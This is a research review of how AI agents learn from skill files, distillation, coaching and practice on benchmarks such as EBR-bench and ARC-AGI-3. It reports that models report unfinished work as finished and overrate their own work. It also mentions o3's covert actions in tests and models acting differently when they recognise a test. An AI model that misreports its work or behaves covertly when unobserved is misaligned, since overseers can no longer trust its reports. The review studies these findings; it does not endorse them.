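Li, Liu and colleagues also had three systems write their own skill files. Each system inspected the task and wrote a file in one session, under instructions not to solve the task. It then attempted the task in a new session, using that file.

| System | No skill file | Its own skill file | Expert skill file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
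| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three did worse with their own files than with none. Some files contained confident mistakes. One listed the units of a 3D scan as millimetres, and the agent that followed it calculated a mass that was off by a factor of about a thousand. The researchers later changed the checking program to accept millimetres too, so even this example is arguable.

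More often, the agents seem not to have used the files at all. In ten of the twelve GPT-5.5 and Gemini attempts that the researchers examined, the agent never opened or mentioned them. But unused files shouldn't lower an agent's score, and missing attempts explain at most about three points of the drop, so much of it remains unexplained.

Models may still be able to write useful procedures. In the workplace study, Belikova and colleagues found that model-written files often worked better than handcrafted ones. Those files were general references for a whole area of work, and the researchers put them directly into the context, so the model didn't have to find them.

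The models in SkillsBench may also have lacked experience to draw on when writing skill files. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) made skill files from the records of five earlier attempts at a task, then tested agents on the same task. In all six combinations of two agents and three sets of tasks, files based on five successes raised the pass rate by 11 to 29 points, and files based on five failures lowered it by 2 to 11 points. But a file made from successes at the same task may contain much of the solution, so these gains are weak evidence that such files help with unfamiliar work.

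Procedures drawn from experience don't always transfer. Belikova and colleagues refined a skill file for handling PDF documents using project managers' tasks, which raised scores on those tasks by 11.7 points. Refining it on data scientists' tasks raised scores on those by 6.2 points. When the researchers swapped the two files, scores fell by 4.8 to 7.5 points. Project managers mostly need summaries of a PDF, while data scientists need to extract its data.

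### When do procedures get in the way?

Expert files lowered the average pass rate on 13 of the 87 SkillsBench tasks. The largest drop was 7.4 points, or four of the 54 attempts at that task, so any single drop could be chance. But judging from the records of the attempts, some files may have done harm by prescribing a method that was correct but slow, or by leading the agent to use a program it couldn't debug.

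One task is to schedule exams, and its files recommend integer programming, an exact but demanding method. Cheng and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed all three attempts without the files, once by using a simpler search, but ran out of time in all three attempts with them. GPT-5.5 passed every attempt with the same files and harness. In one of them, its exact method also failed, but it switched to a simpler one and checked the result. An agent therefore gains more from a procedure if it can tell when to abandon it.

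Cheng and colleagues tested nine configurations and found 32 tasks on which the same files helped some and hurt others. That count probably overstates how often the effect really reverses. If a file made no difference and an agent passed half of its attempts, comparing three attempts with the file to three without it would still show a loss about 34% of the time by chance.

Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *ORAgentBench*, studied guidance for operations research, the mathematics of planning such as delivery routing, staff rostering and factory scheduling. An agent had to write a program that produced a plan. To pass, the plan had to obey every hard rule and be good enough, for example cheap enough. The researchers ran GPT-5.4 on 107 tasks with no guidance, with general skill files, and with files written by experts in the field.

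| Difficulty (tasks) | No guidance | General files | Expert files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (32) | 62.5% | 46.9% | 59.8% |
| Medium (41) | 39.0% | 39.0% | 36.2% |
| Hard (34) | 17.6% | 20.6% | 21.5% |

Expert guidance raised the pass rate by 3.9 points on hard tasks and lowered it by 2.7 points on easy ones. Each change amounts to about one task, and the researchers ran each condition only once, so the pattern is suggestive at best. The drop on easy tasks with general files was larger, at five tasks. Over all 107 tasks, the pass rate was about 39% with or without expert guidance.

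On hard tasks, expert guidance raised the share of the agent's plans that obeyed the rules from 24% to 35%, but many of these valid plans weren't good enough to pass. Li, Cai and colleagues also found that following a procedure could make the agent more confident without making its answer more correct. Completing every recommended check is only weak evidence of success if none of them tests whether the plan is good.

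### Which properties of a skill file matter?

Concise procedures seem to help more than exhaustive ones. Li, Liu and colleagues grouped the SkillsBench tasks by the total length of their skill files.

| Length of skill files | Tasks | Pass rate without | Pass rate with | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest quarter | 22 | 37.6% | 56.6% | 19.0 |
| Second quarter | 22 | 19.8% | 41.2% | 21.5 |
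| Longer half, except the longest 5% | 38 | 39.3% | 53.8% | 14.5 |
| Longest 5% | 5 | 39.3% | 40.0% | 0.7 |

The longest group contains only five tasks, and those tasks may have been harder to help with. Shortening the long files and running the agents again would be a better test, but nobody did this. The number of files shows a similar pattern. Scores rose by 18 to 19 points on tasks with up to three files, and by about ten points on tasks with four or more.

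In *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) rewrote the files for 30 tasks in several versions, ranging from general principles to step-by-step checklists, and added a worked example to one version. Every version raised the pass rate compared with having no file, from 31% to 58–67% for GPT-5.5 and from 26% to 44–52% for DeepSeek V4-Flash.

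The choice of version mattered much less. Checklists scored 0.7 points higher than principles with GPT-5.5 and 6.7 points lower with DeepSeek, but neither difference was statistically reliable. Adding the worked example raised scores by about one point. With 30 tasks, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly 8 to 16 points, so the style of a file may still have a modest effect. In the Kalamang translation experiments, by contrast, almost all of the benefit came from examples. Those experiments separated examples from explanations, whereas Xu and Wu added one example to guidance that already worked.

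Skill files seem to help mainly by giving the agent a reliable procedure to follow. Jiang and colleagues had a language model compare records of the same tasks done with and without the files. The model classified the file as supplying a usable procedure in 65.7% of cases and missing knowledge in only 4.5%. With the files, failures from incorrect software setup fell from 5.3% of attempts to 0.2%, and failures from the wrong output format fell from 7.4% to 3.2%. Reasoning errors barely changed, from 8.3% to 7.4%.

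The 4.5% is probably too low as an estimate for skill files in general. Jiang and colleagues made their files from agents' own attempts, so the files could seldom supply knowledge that the agents couldn't find themselves. Files written with an expert's knowledge can supply it, as the flood file did.

Skill files also created a new source of failure, because agents misapplied or ignored the guidance in 10.0% of cases. Partly for this reason, the files raised the overall pass rate only slightly, from 59.1% to 61.9%, averaged over files made from different mixtures of successes and failures.

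Choosing a file by its topic is also unreliable. In one task from Cheng and colleagues, the agent had to clean up laboratory results recorded in different units. The file that looked most relevant could convert units, but only if the agent already knew which units the results were in. Another file had thresholds for spotting suspicious results and instructions for removing incomplete records. When the researchers reranked five candidate files by how many of the required operations each supported, the pass rate for the top choice rose by 4.3 to 5.8 percentage points. The method is promising, but each gain represents only three or four extra passes in 69 attempts.

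When a task came with several files, Cheng and colleagues got better results by dividing the work into stages with goals, or by specifying which output each step needed from earlier ones, than by only listing the order in which to use the files. People similarly made fewer mistakes when Bhandari and Duncan divided a long set of rules into separate parts.

### Training a description into a model

A skill file leaves the model's weights unchanged. Developers can instead build the effect of a text into the weights, so that the model no longer needs to read it. The best-known method is context distillation, which uses two copies of a model. The teacher has the text in its context, and the student receives the same requests without the text. Training adjusts the student's weights until its responses match the teacher's. For a text *c*, a request *x* and a response *y*, training minimises:

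KL( *p*(teacher writes *y*, given *c* and *x*) ‖ *p*(student writes *y*, given *x*) )

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they match. Suppose a model writes dates in a required format 95% of the time with a skill file (the teacher) and 20% of the time without it (the student). Training pushes the student's rate towards 95% but not beyond it, because the student also learns to copy the teacher's mistakes.

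Anthropic researchers used this method in 2021 to build a long prompt about helpful and honest behaviour into a model. In newer versions, called on-policy distillation, the student writes its own response and the teacher assesses each part of it, so the corrections address mistakes the student actually makes. By 2026 the approach was popular enough to have its own review, *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*. Two papers from September 2026, *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* and *Instruct, Not Answer*, examine which text to give the teacher, such as instructions instead of answers.

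A model can also learn from a description alone. In *Taken out of context* (2023), Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as one named Pangolin that answers in German. The models could later reply in German as Pangolin, even though the training text contained no examples of its answers. Larger models did this better, but it worked only when the training text described each chatbot in many different wordings, whereas a person could do it after hearing one sentence.

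Later experiments show that this kind of training can affect how a model behaves in general. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models from scratch with extra documents describing AI systems that behave well. The share of misaligned answers fell from 45% to 9%, and part of the effect remained after later training.

Another method produces the weight changes directly from a description. It builds on LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and adds a small correction. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has about 16.8 million numbers, but LoRA can represent a correction to it as the product of two thin tables with only 65,536 numbers in total. *Text-to-LoRA* (2025), from Sakana AI, introduced a second network that reads a task description and produces these numbers in one step. That network first had to be trained on hundreds of other tasks. The tests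 mostly used standard problems, such as school mathematics and science questions, so they don't show that the method works for an unfamiliar procedure.

Companies also train models on written specifications of how they should behave. Anthropic published a long constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it to generate training data. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported the results of training models to reason about a short set of rules against covert actions. OpenAI's o3 took such actions in 13% of tests before the training and 0.4% after it. But the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition itself reduced covert actions, so the true improvement may be smaller.

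### Reading a text compared with training on it

Having a model read instructions is cheaper than training it on them, unless it uses the same text very often. The typical skill file online has about 1,200 tokens. At an illustrative price of $2 per million tokens, reading it once costs $0.0024, so a $500 training run would pay for itself after about 208,000 readings. If an agent rereads the file at each of 50 steps, training would pay for itself after about 4,200 tasks, or considerably more if the provider discounts repeated text.

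Training removes one source of unreliability, because the agent no longer has to open a file. But it can have side effects on other abilities, and researchers haven't settled how serious they are. The title of one paper at a 2026 machine-learning conference includes the claim that context distillation "retains post-training capabilities", while the title of another paper from the same year is about why self-distillation sometimes degrades reasoning.

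A trained model keeps what it has learned in every later conversation, whereas a skill file has to be available each time. But anyone can read the file, correct it and give it to a different model. A file is therefore the obvious choice for a company refund policy that changes every few months, while training makes more sense for behaviour that should stay the same everywhere.

### Teaching robots by coaching

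The robotics company Physical Intelligence showed in *π0.7* (April 2026) that a person can talk a robot through a new household task. The paper describes a model that controls robots in response to language. When asked to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, the robot completed part of the task after several false starts. It did much better with step-by-step spoken instructions. After several coached attempts, the researchers used the instructions to fine-tune a separate part of the system that selects the next step. The robot could then do the task without a coach, although nobody had demonstrated it by steering the robot's arms.

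The company's announcement gives no success rates for the air fryer. The task wasn't completely new, since the training data contained two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer and some from another robot arm. The robot could already make the movements, and the coaching taught it which steps to take and in what order.

Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide measurements in *CoachSI*, but these come from simulated kitchens with an AI model as the coach. The robots succeeded on 79% or 86% of single steps, such as opening a cabinet, depending on the model. They often stalled on longer tasks, and once a robot had stalled, simply continuing almost never helped.

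Telling a stalled robot the correct next step made it 4.6 times as likely to complete that step. The gain was 10.5 percentage points, which implies a rise from about 3% to 13%, so most stalled robots stayed stuck. Rewording the original request had no clear effect, and naming the wrong step made success less likely.

The researchers then compared live coaching with training on 18 long tasks.

| Method | Tasks completed |
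|---|---|
| No coach | 47.4% |
| Live coach using camera images | 41.9% |
| Trained on extra human demonstrations | 49.4% |
| Trained on the robot's own successes | 51.9% |
| Trained on successes with the camera-based coach | 56.8% |
| Trained on successes with a coach that received descriptions of the scene | 59.3% |

Live coaching made the robot worse overall, even though it succeeded with coaching on 28.7% of the attempts that had failed without it. These figures imply that the coached robot completed only about 57% of the attempts that had succeeded without a coach. Some of the others would have failed on a second try even without coaching, but constant instructions probably also disrupted a robot that was already doing well.

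Training worked better because it left out the attempts that bad advice had spoiled. Tao and colleagues took only the coached attempts that had succeeded, replaced the coach's instructions with the original request, and fine-tuned the robot on the result. In ordinary context distillation, the student copies whatever the teacher does, including its failures.

In both projects, coaching helped robots combine movements they had already learned. Neither shows that words can teach a robot a new movement, such as the angled blow that students in the toolmaking experiments couldn't learn from speech alone.

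## How do people and AI systems compare when both get the same rules and time to practise?

Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, argues that the main weakness of language models is that they don't get better at a job by doing it. Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, compares teaching a model to teaching the saxophone. A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. Suppose the teacher instead sent each student away at the first mistake and gave notes on what went wrong to the next student, who then had to play Charlie Parker. Patel says this would never work, however good the notes became, and that notes are all a user can give a model.

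After Patel rewrote a few of a model's bad paragraphs, it began to suggest good ones, but it lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often undid a hard-won improvement after summarizing its memory, because the summary left out the reason for the change. Patel estimated a 50% chance that by 2032 AI would learn office work on the job as easily as a person does.

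The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that reinforcement learning could resemble how people learn at work, which is by noticing what went well and adjusting. He thought current systems are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but that these are differences of degree.

Patel's saxophone example favours his argument, because people can't learn fine movements from words alone either, as the toolmaking experiments showed. But much of what someone learns about a card game can be written down. It would count against his broader argument if a model got better at an unfamiliar task when it could keep only its own notes, or if a model improved about as much as people do with the same rules and the same amount of practice.

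### Ten playthroughs of an obscure board game

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a test close to these conditions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, chose a board game about exploring a wilderness. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised how to play it well, and it consists almost entirely of cards, so poor vision doesn't hold them back much. One playthrough covers the first five days of the game's story and takes an experienced person two to four hours. Players have to discover what the 21 possible objectives are.

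People and models both get the rulebook and ten playthroughs. They know that the first eight are for learning and only the last two count. Their result is the better of those two.

A model can't hold even one playthrough in its context. When the context reaches a set length, usually 250,000 tokens, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary, which is called compaction. This happens several times per playthrough. To be sure of keeping a particular lesson, the model has to write it in its notes. The model is in much the same position as Patel's next student, except that it reads notes it wrote itself.

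### No improvement at first

In July 2026, the results fitted Patel's argument. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored no better after 30 playthroughs than at the start. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 outscored models from a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

One reason was poor tactics. Each player has a deck of cards, and the day ends when the deck is empty. Threats cause "fatigue", which removes cards from the deck, so a player who neutralises threats while losing few cards gets more turns.

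| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 3.5 | about 5.3 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | about 7.7 |
| Expert person | 0.6 | about 15 |

The models often pursued objectives recklessly and never learned to stop doing so. They also tried too few types of deck. Before each playthrough, players build a deck by choosing one of four backgrounds, one of four specialties and one of two roles, which gives 32 basic types. The strongest deck may allow a score twice as high as the weakest. But every model used a single type for at least half of its learning playthroughs, and some used the same type for all of them.

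This suggests a different explanation from Patel's. He thinks the notes lose what the learner discovered, but a model that never tries another deck has nothing to write down about it. Eight learning playthroughs cover at most a quarter of the 32 types, so a good learner has to guess from the cards which decks are worth trying.

### Later models improve with practice

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored far higher than earlier models. It got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to *Benjamin Ou*, an Epoch AI page summarising reports by one of the benchmark's researchers. The card let players bypass much of the game, including fatigue and the need to travel efficiently. The best human participant had also exploited it, but earlier models had used it without working out what it could do. Epoch AI considered the strategy legitimate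 but banned the card because it wanted to measure more than whether a model can find "one weird trick".

Models stayed above their old level after the card was banned. Astra's published score comes from games without the card, and Epoch AI reports that frontier models now score above the median person on average and occasionally match the best.

A high score doesn't show that a model has learned anything from practice, because it may have played well from the start. Epoch AI therefore also runs each model with only two playthroughs and tells it to score as high as possible immediately:

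gain from practice = best of the last two playthroughs out of ten − best of two with no practice

In July this gain was around zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one experimental setting, and other frontier models completed two or three more. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. This seems inconsistent with Opus 5.5's earlier gain, but perhaps that gain didn't carry over to the standard setting.

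Smaller gains should be interpreted with some caution, because a model can raise the better of its two scores just by playing less consistently. If scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, the better of two will on average be 0.56*s* above the mean. A model whose standard deviation rose from two objectives to four would therefore gain about 1.1 objectives even if its average score stayed the same. This could account for just over half of a two-objective gain, but only about a fifth of a five-objective one.

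A model can get better at a complicated game even though its long-term memory consists of text, which is the first of the two results that would count against Patel. Whether we can conclude that it improves as much as people do depends on the quality of the comparison with people.

### Giving the models an expert's advice

In the July experiments, Epoch AI also tested whether models would do better with a guide containing all the tactical and strategic advice that one experienced player could think of. Models with the guide completed between 2 and 3.5 more objectives than models that had ten playthroughs and no guide, but still scored far below the expert's 20. Epoch AI called this effect modest, since the guide was close to an answer key.

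The researchers later wrote a more detailed guide, which recommended a specific deck and listed the steps to take in the game. It raised scores more than the first guide did. As in the mushroom example, specific instructions work best when the teacher knows what the learner will face, and here every playthrough covers the same five days. The general advice would probably be more useful to someone who wanted to play the rest of the story, which lasts 20 to 25 days.

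The first guide was too general for those models to apply, which explains at least part of the July result. That result therefore doesn't show that the know-how was impossible to put into words. It is also unclear how much of the problem lay with the models, because the human participants played without a guide. The Frostbite manual helped people a great deal, but it explained what the objects do, and both the people and the models in this test already had the rulebook. Giving the same two guides to new human players would show whether people get more out of an expert's advice than the models do.

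### How good is the comparison with people?

Epoch AI recruited 15 people from its researchers' personal and professional contacts and paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with a 25% bonus for completing at least 10 objectives or 50% for at least 15. Participants played through a text interface built on the same game engine as the models' version, with some extra formatting to make it bearable. Epoch AI strongly discouraged them from looking for help online. Few studies have paid people to practise one unfamiliar task for this long under the same rules as a model.

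The sample is still small, with 13 players left after two of the 15 dropped out. If these were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the median player's score would run from about the third-lowest score to the third-highest. The dropouts matter less, because the median would have fallen by only one place in the ranking if both had stayed and come last.

Previous knowledge is harder to account for. Some participants had already played Earthborne Rangers, while others had little experience of games. The models had probably seen almost nothing about this game but a great deal about others. Before the study, Epoch AI guessed that on a first playthrough a new player would complete between zero and eight objectives, usually nearer zero, and that the July models would beat many such players. A beginner can therefore learn more than a model and still complete fewer objectives.

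Gains from practice are also calculated differently for people and AI systems. A person can't forget the game and start again, so Epoch AI subtracts their best score in the first two playthroughs from their best in the last two. This can overstate what practice added. Suppose someone could complete six objectives from the start, but spends the first two playthroughs exploring and completes only four. If they finish with 12, their measured gain is eight, although practice added only six. Epoch AI acknowledges this problem but doubts that it is large, because its researchers read the records of play and found nobody who treated the early playthroughs as throwaways.

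The card ban also affects the comparison. The people played from mid-July to mid-August 2026, before the ban, and the best of them used the card. Newer models have to play without it, so the top human score is harder to match than before. It is unclear whether the same is true of the median human score, because that depends on how many of the other players exploited the card.

Memory settings can change a model's score by as much as most frontier models had gained from practice by October. In August, Epoch AI compared compaction at 250,000 tokens with compaction at a much higher limit. With the lower limit, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher (about 2.8 of the 21 objectives), and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower (about 2.5 objectives).

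Generality Labs, an independent auditor, examined the benchmark in July. It praised the game as a test but concluded that the setup probably failed to bring out everything models could learn. The models left contradictions in their notes and recorded anecdotes instead of strategy. The auditor suggested making the models reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI refused because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure. That is reasonable for predicting how a model will do in an ordinary job, where nobody is likely to make it keep tidy notes. It is less suitable for finding out how much the best possible notes could help, which is closer to Patel's question.

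### Games without a rulebook

Other tests leave out the rules, so the player has to find them by trial and error. These tests measure how well a model can learn without an explanation, and their results changed very quickly in 2026.

Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) introduced AutumnBench in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning*. It has 43 small grid worlds, such as simulations of growing plants. The player first explores a world with no goal or score and can restart it at any time. They then do one of three tasks in a related world: fill in a hidden part of the final picture by choosing from six options, reach a given arrangement, or say when one of the rules changed. The player doesn't know exactly what the task will be while exploring, so the benchmark separates understanding a world from winning at it.

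The 517 participants did better than Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. More computing power helped the models in some worlds but not in others. All three are 2025 models that their developers have since replaced, so the result is weak evidence about the current gap.

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a newer test with 135 games, in March 2026. Players see a coloured grid and know which actions are available, but not what the actions do or how to win. The score depends on how many levels a player completes and how many actions they need compared with people.

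Models went from near failure to the human standard in about two months. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July 2026, Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% later that month and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and GPT-6.2 100%. But Claude Haiku 5.5, from October, scored only 2.82%, although it got 89% on the first ARC test, which has puzzles with worked examples instead of games.

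GPT-6 Astra also needed little experience to learn the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that even a successful model would have to explore more than a person.

### What gets lost in the notes

The same model can look like a poor learner or an excellent one, depending on what information it retains. ARC Prize ran Astra in a standard setup, where the model carried forward only the notes it wrote, and in a second setup, where OpenAI's software also preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacted long conversations.

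| Reasoning effort | Own notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Patel was therefore right that a model's notes can lose much of what it has worked out. Astra did almost equally well at every level of effort when its reasoning was preserved, and much worse when it had only its notes. However, preserving the reasoning doesn't change the model's weights, so this is the same learning within a session that Patel had already noticed, extended to a whole game. It doesn't show that a model would remember the game the following week.

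Neither setup quite matches what people had. The human participants had no scratch pad, but they could remember what they had just been thinking. A model with only its notes can't, so the 62.7% probably understates how well it learns compared with a person. The setups also make it harder to compare models with each other. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, as saying that different settings for each company raise "a potential parity issue". He accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, as long as ARC Prize reports them along with the cost, but not software built for the test. The rise from 7.78% to 99.95% may therefore exaggerate how much the models themselves improved between July and September.

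The form of the notes matters too. In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write a game's rules as a computer program instead of prose. The software replays the game so far and reports where the program's predictions were wrong. The model can then search for a winning sequence of moves inside the program, without using any actions in the real game. As the model carries out the plan, the software compares each result with the prediction and stops at the first mismatch.

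Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.9% on the ten hardest public ARC-AGI-3 games with this system, but 58.8% when it kept its rules in prose instead of a program. On one level about fitting shapes together, the prose version kept revisiting how the pieces connect and took 1,219 actions, while the program version took 279.

Removing each of the other parts lowered the score by a similar amount, to 62.3% without the checks against past events, 59.2% without the search and 52.4% when the software no longer stopped at surprises. In one game, the model assumed that it could reuse refuelling stations. It carried on for 42 actions after the first sign that this was wrong, went back to an empty station and ran out of fuel.

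These results come from only ten games, and the games suit the method because the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. A program could hardly record what Patel's editors learn about his taste. But a program is also a written text, so the experiment suggests that written notes need not be a poor substitute for memory. A text that the learner can test against experience seems to work much better than one it can only reread.

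Zeng and colleagues also tested the system on MazeBench, where a player collects gems over tens of thousands of moves. GPT-6 Astra reached the median score of the top 50 human players. So the gains from written rules can extend to tasks much longer than a short puzzle.

### Which people count as the human baseline?

Under guidance on human baselines, such as a checklist Kevin Wei and colleagues published in 2025, evaluators should explain whom they recruited and give people and models the same tasks and instructions. The tests in this comparison mostly use the same tasks and instructions for both. They differ much more in how they turn many people's results into one human standard.

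| Test | People | Human standard |
|---|---|---|
| EBR-bench | 13 | The average and the best person |
| AutumnBench | 517 | The 80th percentile of 20 attempts at each problem |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 458 | The median number of actions among people who completed the level |

AutumnBench's human standard, as PPC Land's *MIT researchers expose major gaps in AI world understanding* describes it, is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, which is much higher than a typical person's score. On a problem that people get either right or wrong, five correct attempts are enough for a full mark, so a problem that three-quarters of people fail can count as one that "humans" solve. The standard was meant to represent someone who is paying attention, since inattention is a real concern with paid online volunteers, but it also removes many honest mistakes. People may well have beaten the 2025 models by any measure,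 but the size of their lead is less certain.

ARC-AGI-3 has a similar problem. ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, but this means only that at least two people beat each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists all 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) succeeded. All ten people who tried the easiest game beat it, compared with two of the 14 who tried one of the hardest.

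Some of these failures had little to do with ability. The participants were members of the public who came to a test centre in San Francisco. They had 90 minutes, one attempt per game and a bonus of only $5 for each game they beat, on top of about $130 for attending. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) notes that a few of them made little effort and clicked through the games. With more time or more money at stake, people would surely have beaten more games. But ARC Prize revised or dropped games that people found too difficult, so the 42% applies to games chosen to be within human reach.

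The human baseline for the number of actions is based only on people who completed the level. When only two people finished a game, the baseline for its final level comes from those two. A model that scores 100% has therefore matched people who were good at each level, on every level of every game. A typical participant would do far worse, failing more than half of the games.

A claim that at least one person solved each task is even harder to compare with one model's score. Zeng and colleagues mention DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules. The best model in the original study won 71.4% of the games, while at least one person had won each game at the first attempt. If ten people try a game and each has a 20% chance of winning, at least one will win 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The group could therefore appear to solve nearly every game even though its average member won one in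 five. A fair comparison would count a game as solved if any of ten different models won it.

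## Do AI systems recognise when they have not learned a task?

AI systems can often predict, somewhat better than chance, which tasks they will fail, but most predict success much more often than they achieve it. They also frequently report unfinished work as finished, and they seldom ask for information missing from an instruction.

Researchers test whether a model can predict its own success by asking how likely it is to succeed and comparing its answer with the result. To find out whether an agent notices its errors, they compare its account of its work with the work itself. To test whether it asks for help, they remove something from the instructions and count the useful questions it asks.

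### Measuring confidence

Suppose a model says it has a 90% chance of completing each of ten tasks, and then completes six. Its calibration error is its average confidence minus its success rate:

calibration error = 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30

The model is overconfident by 30 percentage points. A negative result would mean that it was underconfident.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If a model assigns 100% confidence to five tasks and 20% to five others, and completes three of each, its average confidence and its success rate are both 60%. Its calibration error is zero, although its confidence was off by 40 points in each group. Researchers therefore often group predictions by confidence and average the size of the gaps between confidence and success rate. This average, called the expected calibration error, is 0.40 here.

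Another measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. The model that gave 90% confidence ten times and succeeded six times scores (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.33. If it had given 60% each time, it would have scored 0.24.

If a model succeeds on six of ten tasks and assigns 60% confidence to every one, its confidence matches its success rate, but the user can't tell which four tasks to check. Researchers therefore separately measure discrimination, the chance that a model was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

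### Predicting success before starting

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) showed that language models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. Later researchers extended this to tasks.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks. The prompt warned that a wrong prediction could lead to a very serious mistake. Every model still overestimated its success, although most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

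The researchers then offered each model a series of nine contracts. The model could decline a contract, or accept it and earn $1 for a correct program or lose $1 for an incorrect one. Half of the tasks were within its ability, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only those it could complete would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. The model could see all its earlier results, and the researchers told it to treat failures as a sign of overconfidence.

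On the ninth contract, every model still predicted an average chance of success above 50%. But the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to decline more contracts and earned much more, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. The successful models had mainly become more cautious, and only slightly better at telling the tasks they would complete from those they would fail. Their caution raised their earnings because the contracts they doubted were more often the ones they would have failed. Barkan and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning so that the models couldn't solve a task before predicting the result, which may have made the predictions worse.

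Overconfidence persists in some newer models. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on two sets of command-line tasks from the descriptions alone. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 points on one set and 15 on the other. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38 and 41 points.

A model also has to adjust what it does when its confidence is low. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) tested nine models on 100 problems. The models were generally more accurate on problems when their confidence beforehand was higher, but none consistently reasoned for longer when its confidence was low.

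### Judging work in progress and afterwards

An agent's confidence partway through a task should match the chance that the whole task will succeed, according to *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026). The correctness of the current step is a poor substitute, because there may be many ways to solve the task.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, collected such estimates for 100 difficult programming tasks. A second copy of each model made the estimates, so they closely approximate self-assessment.

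| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Estimate three-quarters of the way through | Estimate after finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 17% | 61% |

Confidence fell during the work about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so the fall is weak evidence of a growing awareness of trouble. The final estimates were hardly better at separating successes from failures, with discrimination between 0.51 and 0.58. The copies could read the finished code but not run it, and they apparently found it convincing whether or not it worked.

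Asking the copies to look for bugs reduced the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the request lowered confidence in good and bad code about equally. A simple statistical correction to the original estimates reduced that model's calibration error to 0.01. Such a correction can lower an average estimate from 73% to 35%, but it can't identify which programs are wrong.

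Some more recent models overrate their work, but at least one usually underrates it. In preliminary experiments for *AgentTime* (2026), Ofengenden and Andriushchenko had agents rebuild programs without seeing the original code, then score their own results from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by about 20 points on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated its work. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its work by more than 10 points.

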